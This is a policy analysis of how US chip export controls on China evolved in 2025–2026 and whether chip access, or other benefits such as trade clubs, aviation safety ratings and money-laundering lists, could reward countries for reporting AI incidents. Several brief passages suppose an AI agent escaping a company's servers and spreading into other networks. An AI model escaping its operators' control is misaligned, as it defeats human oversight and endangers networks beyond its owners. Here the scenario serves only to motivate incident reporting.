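Chip leverage over a country can end because the seller trades access for something else or has already cut the country off, or because the country refuses to buy or makes enough chips of its own. During 2025 and 2026, American and Chinese policy moved partway towards all four.

The United States traded chip access away first. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. In December, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exporters had to show that sales wouldn't reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China couldn't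 exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

None of these terms required China to report AI incidents or do anything else about AI safety. Washington could have asked for such a commitment when it made the concession. After that, it could offer access to the H200 as a reward for reporting only if it first withdrew that access.

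The administration also shelved a 2025 Commerce Department rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. The rule extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a firm already on the department's blacklist. If Washington relaxes a control to settle one dispute, it can't offer the same concession as a reward in another.

China, meanwhile, was turning chips away. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials stopped H200s at the border, and the authorities warned technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary, according to NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*. The officials didn't say whether this was a ban or a temporary measure. Feith says China had received no H200s by April, and suggests that some in Beijing wanted to force Chinese laboratories to use chips from Huawei, China's leading chip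 designer. Others may have been holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation, or already getting better chips by renting and smuggling.

The refusal was never complete. Nvidia sold China US$2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Beijing seems to have been rationing American chips to protect Huawei's market without leaving its own AI companies short of chips.

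Those companies wanted more chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. But the Chinese government decides whether to report an incident to Washington, and it may be prepared to do without the chips even when companies badly want them. Chip leverage affects that decision only if Beijing already thinks the companies' losses matter, or if the companies can persuade it that they do.

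### After the November rule

The United States then cut off much of what remained. On 17 November Nvidia told investors, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the loudest advocate of selling to China, had left the previous week in a scandal over an affair with a woman under investigation for possibly helping Chinese spies and chip smugglers. He returned to the job on 23 November, but Kok and colleagues found that few people in China expected his return to restore supplies.

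Three days after Nvidia's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. So at least for a time, the government was permitting sales that the company wouldn't make. A government that offers chips as a reward depends on a private firm to deliver them, and a firm under investigation may decide the Chinese market isn't worth the trouble.

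The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since 19 November, targets rented computing power by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies with Chinese parents more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a tiny amount by the standards of AI training. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can also need authorisation if the operator later starts renting them to such customers. If an operator refuses to say who its customers are, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before selling to that operator.

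Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have ninety days to get permission or face restrictions on the chips they can buy in future. A Malaysian operator therefore has to choose between its Chinese tenants and its next order from Nvidia. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

Chinese companies felt the effect within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the reduced access "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a US$480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had already missed a November release date for its next model, and the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another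 developer, told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

All this shows that American chips still matter to Chinese AI companies, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would report an AI incident to get them back. Neither government's public account of the Shenzhen meeting connects chips with incident reporting.

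After a cut-off, the United States can offer relief but has much less left to threaten. The new rule leaves room for relief because Commerce will review licence applications case by case and has published no criteria. In principle, officials could approve more computing power for companies from a country that reported its incidents. They could also time these approvals to help introduce whatever replaces chip leverage.

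Offering chip licences in return for incident reports has three difficulties. First, the licences may not last. The US banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them in July, then allowed the H200 in December, but it was no longer available by the following November. A Chinese official has little reason to disclose an embarrassing failure for a licence that may not last a year. Second, Congress may restrict the administration's ability to grant licences. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would make Commerce notify and certify to Congress before approving sensitive chip exports. Third, companies may refuse business that a licence allows. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia's distributors have told customers they won't sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses, even below the legal limit.

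The cut-off may also be incomplete. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power there. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shopping and video apps. The two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the known rented capacity, belong to a company that gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If Commerce interprets the exemption broadly, much of that business could continue. ChinaTalk estimates from its model that every ten percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops would delay China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

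### When China could do without American chips

Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind".

Both men were defending restrictions, but independent estimates broadly support them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports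 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's prospects. It calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if they made nothing else, and that they are on track to meet large domestic demand. But this is mostly about dies, and a working AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI says China lacks. If Chinese memory makers expand faster than expected, or smugglers bring in more memory, China would have the dies to use with it.

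Huawei says a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Analysts told VOA that in 2027 Huawei systems might partly fill the gap left by overseas computing, though they expected Chinese models to fall further behind first. Meanwhile, China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

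China can ignore an offer of chips once it has enough computing power for its own purposes, which comparisons of Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales don't measure. IFP's forecast is more useful. Before the November rule, it expected China to still depend heavily on American-designed chips in 2027, for about 65% of its computing power. But IFP also found that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, while the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies can stay that close with so much less computing power, extra chips may be worth less to Beijing than the hardware gap suggests.

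Experts also disagree about whether withholding chips makes the leverage run out sooner. David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses argues that the controls will speed up China's self-sufficiency by giving it a motive to develop its own chips, however long it takes. Nvidia has made a similar argument for selling to China, saying that Chinese competitors will get the market if American chips are kept out. Feith replies that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip restrictions.

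Feith is probably right that China would be building a chip industry anyway, but the restrictions can still add to that effort, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei even when Huawei's chip is worse. Chip access gives the most leverage over a country that keeps buying American chips, puts off building its own, and believes that supplies will continue if it cooperates and stop if it doesn't. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 have made it hard to believe that cooperation will keep supplies coming. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China's main lesson was not to depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders.

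Nobody has established when chip leverage over China will end. It ends when Beijing stops changing its decisions to get American chips. That could happen well before Huawei catches up, so estimates of how many chips Huawei will make in 2028 don't settle the date. In January 2026, China turned back H200s, which Feith calls "far beyond anything China can produce at scale". The leverage could also revive if a new generation of chips made a much greater difference to what AI can do. If both governments expected the leverage to end, it would weaken as an incentive before then.

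### Countries that make no chips

The leverage should last longer over countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, which have growing demand for AI but no company like Huawei. Before November 2026, American rules required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials thought buyers there were especially likely to pass chips on to China.

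In January 2025 the Biden administration planned to ration chips across most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave close allies almost free access, gave China and other arms-embargoed countries none, and set national limits for dozens of countries in between. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that a company from one of these middle countries could get more than six times its country's normal allowance if the Commerce Department certified it. To qualify, the company had to meet American compliance rules and reassess its business with embargoed countries.

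This came fairly close to the bargain a reporting regime would need, since those who met set duties would have received more chips. A duty to report AI incidents could have been another condition of certification. But the Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of how middle countries would have responded.

Malaysia may be an example of this leverage working. Shortly before the new American rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American pressure over smuggling had been building for months, though the minister may have had other reasons. The US Commerce Department has since said that it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing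 import restrictions or blacklisting companies.

Few of these countries have a leading AI developer, so they would have fewer serious incidents of their own to report, but they do host models developed elsewhere. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's servers there, the Malaysian government might be able to find out and warn others even if Beijing chose not to.

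China could weaken this leverage by starting to export AI chips in quantity, which would give these countries another supplier, although Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. The November rule could also weaken it, because chips going to the five newly listed countries need no licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments. A government that refused to report incidents could therefore still host an American company's data centre, unless the US government was willing to penalise American companies.

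Other governments cannot use chips to get the United States to report incidents, because it controls the supply. This matters because American laboratories were responsible for some of the most serious known incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. China does have some leverage over the United States through its hold on rare earths.

### Export controls in the talks themselves

A drawback of using chips as leverage is that it means discussing them, which can invite protests. The Chinese delegation used the Geneva talks of May 2024 partly to protest against American restrictions on AI technology, which had included chip controls for a year and a half. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of any new dialogue partly because of this experience.

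Bessent, by contrast, said in May 2026 that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). On this view the chip controls help, since they protect the lead that makes China willing to talk. China agreed to an incident channel four months later with most of the controls still in place, so the controls don't rule out agreement. But Beijing may have wanted the channel for its own protection, whoever was ahead.

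An offer of relief from the November rule would make export controls the main issue in the talks. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to withhold cooperation on incidents until the US granted licences, and American negotiators would suspect that each report was an attempt to get more chips. This is another reason to keep the emergency channel out of any such bargain.

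## What makes an incentive last

A country that hides an AI incident gains at once, and it loses something only later, if the truth comes out. An incentive for honest reporting therefore depends on what membership will be worth in future years, and this is where chips do badly. A lasting replacement would have to pass five tests:

- Exclusion: the other members can keep the benefit from a country that breaks the rules.
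- Replacement: that country can't soon make the benefit itself or get it from someone else.
- Renewal: the benefit arrives afresh each year, so there is always more of it to lose.
- Cost: withholding the benefit hurts the other members so little that the threat is believable.
- Restoration: a country that complies keeps the benefit, and one that returns to compliance gets it back.

The exclusion and cost tests come from the economic theory of clubs, groups whose members share the cost of something they all enjoy. According to *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), one condition for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.

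Russia shows how an incentive can fail the replacement test. The United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014 and tightened them over the following years. The political scientist Daniel McDowell, whose work appears in Gates Forum's *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024), explains that Vladimir Putin's government responded by reducing its dependence on the dollar. Repeated sanctions gave Russia both a reason and the time to find alternatives, so by the time Putin was deciding whether to invade Ukraine, the threat of more sanctions had lost much of its force.

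American sanctions often fail the restoration test. In the same volume, Daniel Drezner describes a "ratchet effect" in which sanctions are easy to impose and hard to lift, particularly when Congress has authorised them. A government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has little reason to change its behaviour.

### When hiding an incident pays

A country with an incident it could hide will report it, if it weighs only costs and benefits, when

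*gain from hiding ≤ chance of discovery × value of the membership it would lose*

The value of membership is the sum of the benefits the country expects in future years, minus each year's cost of reporting, with later years counting for less. The country does better by reporting an incident than by hiding it, or at least no worse, if G ≤ p × Σ δᵗ(bₜ − c). G is the one-time gain from hiding, p is the chance of discovery, bₜ is the benefit t years from now, c is the yearly cost of reporting, and δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before. The sum starts next year and stops when the country would choose to leave anyway.

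An example with invented numbers shows why duration matters. Suppose a country loses 2 a year by reporting and would save 12 by hiding one bad incident. The other countries have a 0.5 chance of discovering the concealment, and if they do, they expel the country permanently. The country values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before.

Suppose the benefit of membership is access to chips, worth 10 today but halving every two years as the country builds its own.

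| Years from now | Value of chip access | After reporting cost of 2 | Weight | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 5.07 | 0.900 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.810 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 1.54 | 0.729 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.656 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −0.23 | – | The country leaves |

The last column adds up to about 8.4. With a 0.5 chance of discovery, the country expects to lose about 4.2 by hiding the incident, far less than the 12 it saves by doing so. It therefore hides the incident even today, while chip access is still worth 10. Better detection wouldn't change this, because the country would lose only 8.4 even if discovery were certain.

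Now suppose membership brings a steady benefit of 5 a year, half of what chips are worth at the start. The country gains 3 a year after subtracting the burden of reporting. The weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9, so membership is worth 3 × 9 = 27. The expected loss is 0.5 × 27 = 13.5, which is more than 12, so the country reports.

If the chance of discovery falls to 0.25, the expected loss is 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, and the country goes back to hiding incidents. The members could restore honest reporting by raising the benefit to about 7.3 a year or the chance of discovery to about 0.45. A steady benefit makes it worthwhile to look for ways to discover more incidents, though how to do so is a separate problem.

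The cost test matters as much as detection because the chance of discovery in this calculation is the chance that members both discover the concealment and act on it. If they detect half of all concealed incidents but punish only half of those, because punishment would hurt their own companies, the result is the same 6.75.

Unreliable benefits also weaken the incentive. Suppose an honest member has a one-in-twenty chance each year of permanently losing its access anyway, perhaps because of a tariff dispute. The expected loss from hiding an incident then drops from 13.5 to about 8.8, and the country hides it. American policy on selling chips to China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026, so Beijing has reason to fear a much higher risk than one in twenty.

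The example assumes that a country keeps the 12 even if others discover what it hid. If it lost that gain on discovery, it would expect to save only 6 by hiding at a 0.5 chance of discovery, or 9 at 0.25, but its choice would be the same in all three cases. The assumption that expulsion is permanent matters more. If members suspended the country for only three years, its expected loss would fall from 13.5 to about 3.7. Members therefore have to let countries back in, but not so soon that a country loses little by hiding an incident.

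### Treaties with no one to enforce them

Environmental treaties face a similar problem. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) compares protecting the ozone layer, among other problems, to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player follows its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. No world government can force a country to keep its promises, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning each country must prefer staying in to leaving, given how the others would respond.

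Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study such treaties. In the first, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly, and a threat to punish cheating counts only if it is "renegotiation-proof", meaning that members wouldn't prefer to drop the punishment and start afresh once a country had cheated. Barrett found in both models that when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would achieve alone.

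Nordhaus explains why in the case of climate change. Each country that joins makes the treaty more demanding, because members then also take account of the damage their emissions do to the newcomer. The more demanding the treaty, the more a country saves by leaving, and it still benefits from most of what the others do. In a simple version with ten identical countries, only groups of two last. The average carbon price (the charge for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide) is then twice what countries would choose alone, but only a fifth of the best level for all of them.

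These results are less discouraging for AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a group of two countries is the kind that lasts. Nordhaus suggests that their 2014 climate agreement may have been an example. But carbon dioxide emissions are relatively well measured, whereas neither country can easily tell whether the other is hiding AI incidents.

Members also have to be willing to carry out the punishment. Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, which are limited to the subject of the treaty, from external ones, which use something else, such as trade. The obvious internal penalty in an AI reporting regime is to stop sharing reports with a country that hides its own, but this may hurt the country that imposes it. If American officials withhold a lesson about how an AI agent escaped, Chinese developers are more likely to have the same accident,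 and their agent may end up in American networks.

According to Nordhaus, Barrett's later review of existing treaties found that very few got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have alone, and those few used external penalties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members, is a well-known example. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a similar finding by Hoffman and colleagues that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Neither finding proves that trade penalties would make a reporting treaty work, because governments may have been more willing to accept strong enforcement in treaties they already wanted to keep.

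### What Nordhaus's climate club adds

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would each adopt a minimum carbon price. As an external penalty, they would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, using four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from zero to 10%.

With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, every region joined when tariffs were 2% or more. At $50, the club needed tariffs of at least 5% to achieve more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, except with the highest tariffs, the club achieved little more than countries would have achieved alone, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting their emissions so steeply.

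Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would gain from joining a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, assuming the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff on non-members, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year inside the club and gain $7 billion a year outside it, where it would benefit from other countries' emissions cuts at almost no expense. Joining would therefore cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining.

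Of that $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion is losses the United States would avoid from other countries' tariffs, and $36.7 billion, about 70%, is what it would gain from its own tariffs on the countries still outside. In this example, most of the reward for joining would therefore shrink as those countries joined. The penalty for staying out would grow, because more countries would be charging the tariffs.

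Nordhaus's results are an encouraging sign that countries would join an AI regime. Setting up a reporting office is much cheaper than rebuilding an energy system, so a fairly small reward might be enough. The results are much less informative about whether members would report honestly, because the model deals with carbon prices, which other members can see, and not with incidents that a member could hide.

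The model also assumes that each country makes a single decision, considers only its own national welfare and doesn't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Without such a change, a country penalised for hiding an AI incident could retaliate, as China did when it restricted rare earths in response to American trade pressure.

Tariffs pass the cost test in the model because moderate ones benefit the country that imposes them. Nordhaus points out that many other sanctions "penalize the penalizer". European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. A ban on a foreign AI product resembles those sanctions more than a tariff, because local customers lose a product they had chosen and the government collects no revenue.

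A penalty limited to AI products could also be too narrow. Nordhaus concluded that charging imports only for the carbon emitted in making them would do little to persuade countries to join. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A country that sells little AI abroad would likewise lose little from a penalty on AI products. Extending the penalty to all trade would make it stronger, but Nordhaus warns that his own scheme would put the trading system at risk and that governments should not use the method "for every worthy initiative".

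### Norris's three conditions

William Norris's conditions for economic pressure, which Andrade used in China Focus to explain why the trade war failed, provide a check on the five tests. The target must need the trade more than the other side does (asymmetry), it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price (inelasticity), and the demand must be one it can accept (proportionality). On proportionality, Andrade adds that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

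Inelasticity is similar to the replacement test. Andrade's example is the trade war, in which American tariffs were meant to reduce dependence on China. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total goods imports kept rising as companies turned to suppliers in Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Advanced chips have so far been much harder to replace.

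Asymmetry overlaps with the cost test. Andrade notes that several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, earned more revenue in China than in the United States, so cutting off sales also hurts American firms. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) likewise models a country's power over a trading partner as coming from unequal dependence on imports.

But pressure can work without much asymmetry. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, recounts how Russia used gas supplies to win a 25-year extension of its naval lease in Ukraine, even though the two countries were about equally vulnerable to a break. One case doesn't disprove the need for asymmetry, but it suggests that members of an AI regime can apply pressure even if withholding access would hurt them too. They have to be willing to accept that harm, and the other country has to believe they are.

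Proportionality favours incident reporting, because asking China to disclose accidents is a much smaller demand than asking it to give up technological self-sufficiency. But some incidents, such as a failure in a military system or one that reveals a secret surveillance programme, are much more damaging to disclose. In the terms of the example, hiding one might save a government 100 instead of 12, and no plausible trade benefit would persuade it to report. A regime would do better to exclude these cases openly, and leave any urgent danger to the emergency channel, than to write a duty that every member expects the others to break.

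The three conditions leave out renewal and restoration, perhaps because they are about winning a single concession. A reporting regime needs a country to make the same concession year after year.

### Where the model is weak

The model treats a country as one actor that weighs all its gains and losses together, but the people who decide whether to hide an incident are rarely the ones who would bear the losses. Hiding it may save a laboratory's reputation and a minister's job, while the country's exporters lose their foreign customers. The national loss of 13.5 exceeds the gain of 12, but that difference may not matter to the officials deciding.

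In *Typology of Security Externalities Memo* (2021), Norris stresses that companies conduct most international commerce and that states exert economic power by changing companies' incentives. Companies often respond only in part. According to China Focus, 81% of the Japanese multinationals operating in China between 2012 and 2022 adopted some strategy to reduce their risk there, but at most 20% decoupled. A market access condition has an advantage here because the developer that hid the incident would itself lose the sales.

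The target government's political position also matters. *A political theory of economic statecraft*, a book chapter, argues that the success of economic pressure depends on the political costs it creates for that government at home and abroad. Beijing turned away H200 chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, so a benefit can be valuable to industry and still have little effect on the government.

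A second weakness is that every number in the example is a guess, including the value of 12 for hiding an incident, and the true value will differ from one incident to the next. With a steady benefit of 5 and a 0.5 chance of discovery, a country would report an incident if hiding it saved 13.5 or less, and hide it if it saved more. The regime could collect many minor reports and miss the most serious failures, although serious failures may also be harder to keep secret. The comparison between a fading benefit and a steady one is more reliable than any of the totals.

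Leaders may also care less about the future than the example assumes. If they value each year at 0.88 times the year before, instead of 0.9, the expected loss from hiding an incident falls from 13.5 to 11, and the country hides it. At 0.8, the expected loss is 6.

A leader who expects to leave office in four years, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, would put the loss at only about 4.6. That is barely more than the 4.2 for chips, because the steady benefit is worth more than chips mainly in later years. This applies to Washington as well as Beijing, since American laboratories also have incidents to report and presidents serve four-year terms. To persuade such a leader to report, the regime would have to offer a benefit of almost 10 a year instead of 5.

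## How other fields have tied market access to safety rules

Governments have made market access depend on safety rules since about 1990. Members of the Montreal Protocol refuse to trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. The United States restricts flights by foreign airlines if their home government supervises them poorly. Banks worldwide become more cautious about a country once an intergovernmental body lists its money-laundering controls as weak.

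### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, commits its members to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. If just some countries had stopped making CFCs, factories could have moved to other countries and exported from there.

The treaty's trade rules, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, were meant to prevent this. Members had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1 January 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those, and to consider banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC.

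The trade ban meant that a country outside the agreement would lose customers if it made CFCs and suppliers if it bought them. The threat was easy to believe because members had already agreed to stop using the chemicals and so gave up little by imposing the ban.

Deciding whom to exclude is simple, because a country has either ratified the treaty or it hasn't. A country that hasn't ratified can still keep trading if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. A member that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical.

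Failing to report may also have been enough to lose access. According to an archived memo from an office called the Global Atmosphere Division, countries that had not ratified the treaty's 1990 amendment or submitted the relevant data by 12 May 1993 would count as outsiders for the chemicals added by that amendment. If the memo describes the practice correctly, this rule is the closest the treaty comes to an incentive for reporting. It would only have worked against countries that sent nothing, because a false report is harder to detect than a missing one.

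Every member of the United Nations has joined the Protocol, but the trade ban was not the only reason. In 1990 the Protocol's members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for giving up the chemicals. By then chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made the phase-out cheaper for everyone. China and India had held out for financial help, and after the fund was agreed, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money probably mattered more to them than the import ban, which had started in January 1990 without bringing them in, although it was still new.

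The ban probably did more to stop countries from profiting by staying outside. Without it, a country with a chemical industry could have sold to the customers that members' factories had stopped supplying. The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the ban, the fund and the substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other, and no countries remain outside to compare with members. The outcome fits Nordhaus's finding that a small trade penalty can be enough when joining is cheap.

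### Rating other governments' aviation oversight

In August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, without inspecting the airlines themselves. Under the *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA checks whether a country's aviation authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy.

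The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires a scheduled airline to get a country's permission to fly there and lets the country attach conditions. The United States therefore didn't need to change international law to tie market access to safety rules.

FAA inspectors and an aviation lawyer typically spend a week in the country, working through a published checklist. It covers eight elements:

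- aviation legislation;
- operating regulations;
- the structure and functions of the authority;
- the qualifications and training of its staff;
- technical guidance and safety information;
- licensing and certification;
- surveillance of airlines;
- how the authority resolves safety problems.

A country must pass all eight to be rated Category 1. If it fails any, the FAA holds final discussions with the country's officials, who can present corrections, before publishing a Category 2 rating.

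Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US services but can't add new ones, and airlines that don't yet fly to the United States can't start. American airlines also can't sell seats under their own names on the restricted airlines' flights, an arrangement called codesharing. Passengers hardly notice the freeze at first because existing flights continue, but it costs the restricted airlines more each year as their competitors expand.

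Mexico went through the whole process between 2020 and 2023. The FAA reassessed its aviation agency from October 2020 to February 2021 and found several failures to meet ICAO standards. The FAA announced the downgrade to Category 2 on 25 May 2021 in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico's deputy transport minister, Carlos Moran, expected a quick recovery and hoped it would take less than three months, according to Reuters' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*.

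Mexico took almost 28 months to regain its Category 1 rating. It had already changed its civil aviation law after the audit, as Holland & Knight's *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit* (2021) explains, but the new legislation evidently wasn't enough. A year after the downgrade, Mexico was still in Category 2 and awaiting another assessment. The FAA sent experts several times to help and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

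The delay hurt Mexican airlines. Aeromexico couldn't fly newly delivered planes to the United States, and Volaris had to put several new routes on hold. Diana Olivares, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber, told Skift (2023) that the downgrade had cost the country's airlines more than $1 billion, though she had an obvious interest in a high figure.

Market shares are better evidence. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) puts Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market at 32% before the downgrade and about 27% in the first half of 2023. Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* (2024) reports a fall from 26.5% to 21%, then a recovery to 27.3% by November 2023. The two sources must use different counting methods, but both show a loss of about five percentage points.

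The pressure seems to have worked, in that Mexico spent more than two years trying to satisfy the FAA. But the FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010, so the improvements that won back Category 1 the first time either didn't last or no longer met the standard.

Thailand had much less to lose from a downgrade. The FAA downgraded it in 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers, and restored its rating only in April 2025. According to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025), Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them even after the restoration. Thailand may also have had more to fix, so two cases can't prove that the size of the market explains the difference. Still, a country whose airlines don't fly to the US has little reason to hurry when the threat is a freeze on US flights.

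The FAA's notice of proposed changes, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), reports that two-thirds of the aviation authorities in the agency's first assessments were deficient. The agency says oversight around the world has improved tangibly since then. This is hard to confirm from the ratings, because the FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or codeshare with American airlines, and it drops inactive countries from the list.

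The 2024 notice also proposed adding an asterisk to a country's Category 1 rating once the FAA had told the country it would be reassessed. The asterisk would warn travellers without restricting flights. A similar warning could be useful in any regime that needs a step between full access and a penalty, although publicly announcing a suspicion can do some damage. The FAA also wanted to drop inactive countries after two years instead of four, because it had found that ratings become unreliable without regular contact between the FAA and the country's aviation authority.

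### Lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body created by the G7, sets standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its Forty Recommendations. The FATF has no formal power to make them comply, but it publishes two lists of those that fall short, known as the grey list and the black list.

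*Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) explains how a country gets onto the grey list. Its peers rate how well its laws meet each of the 40 recommendations, in rounds that last several years. Since 2013 they have also rated 11 outcomes meant to show whether the laws work in practice. Under the rules at the time of the study, a country faced a special review if, for example, it failed or only partly met 20 or more recommendations, or scored low on six or more outcomes.

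The country then had a year to improve before the formal review began. If it made too little progress, FATF drew up an action plan with its government, required a high-level political commitment to carry it out, and could place the country on the grey list. To get off the list, the country has to complete all or nearly all of the plan. FATF then sends a team to check that the reforms are under way and that the government has the will and capacity to sustain them.

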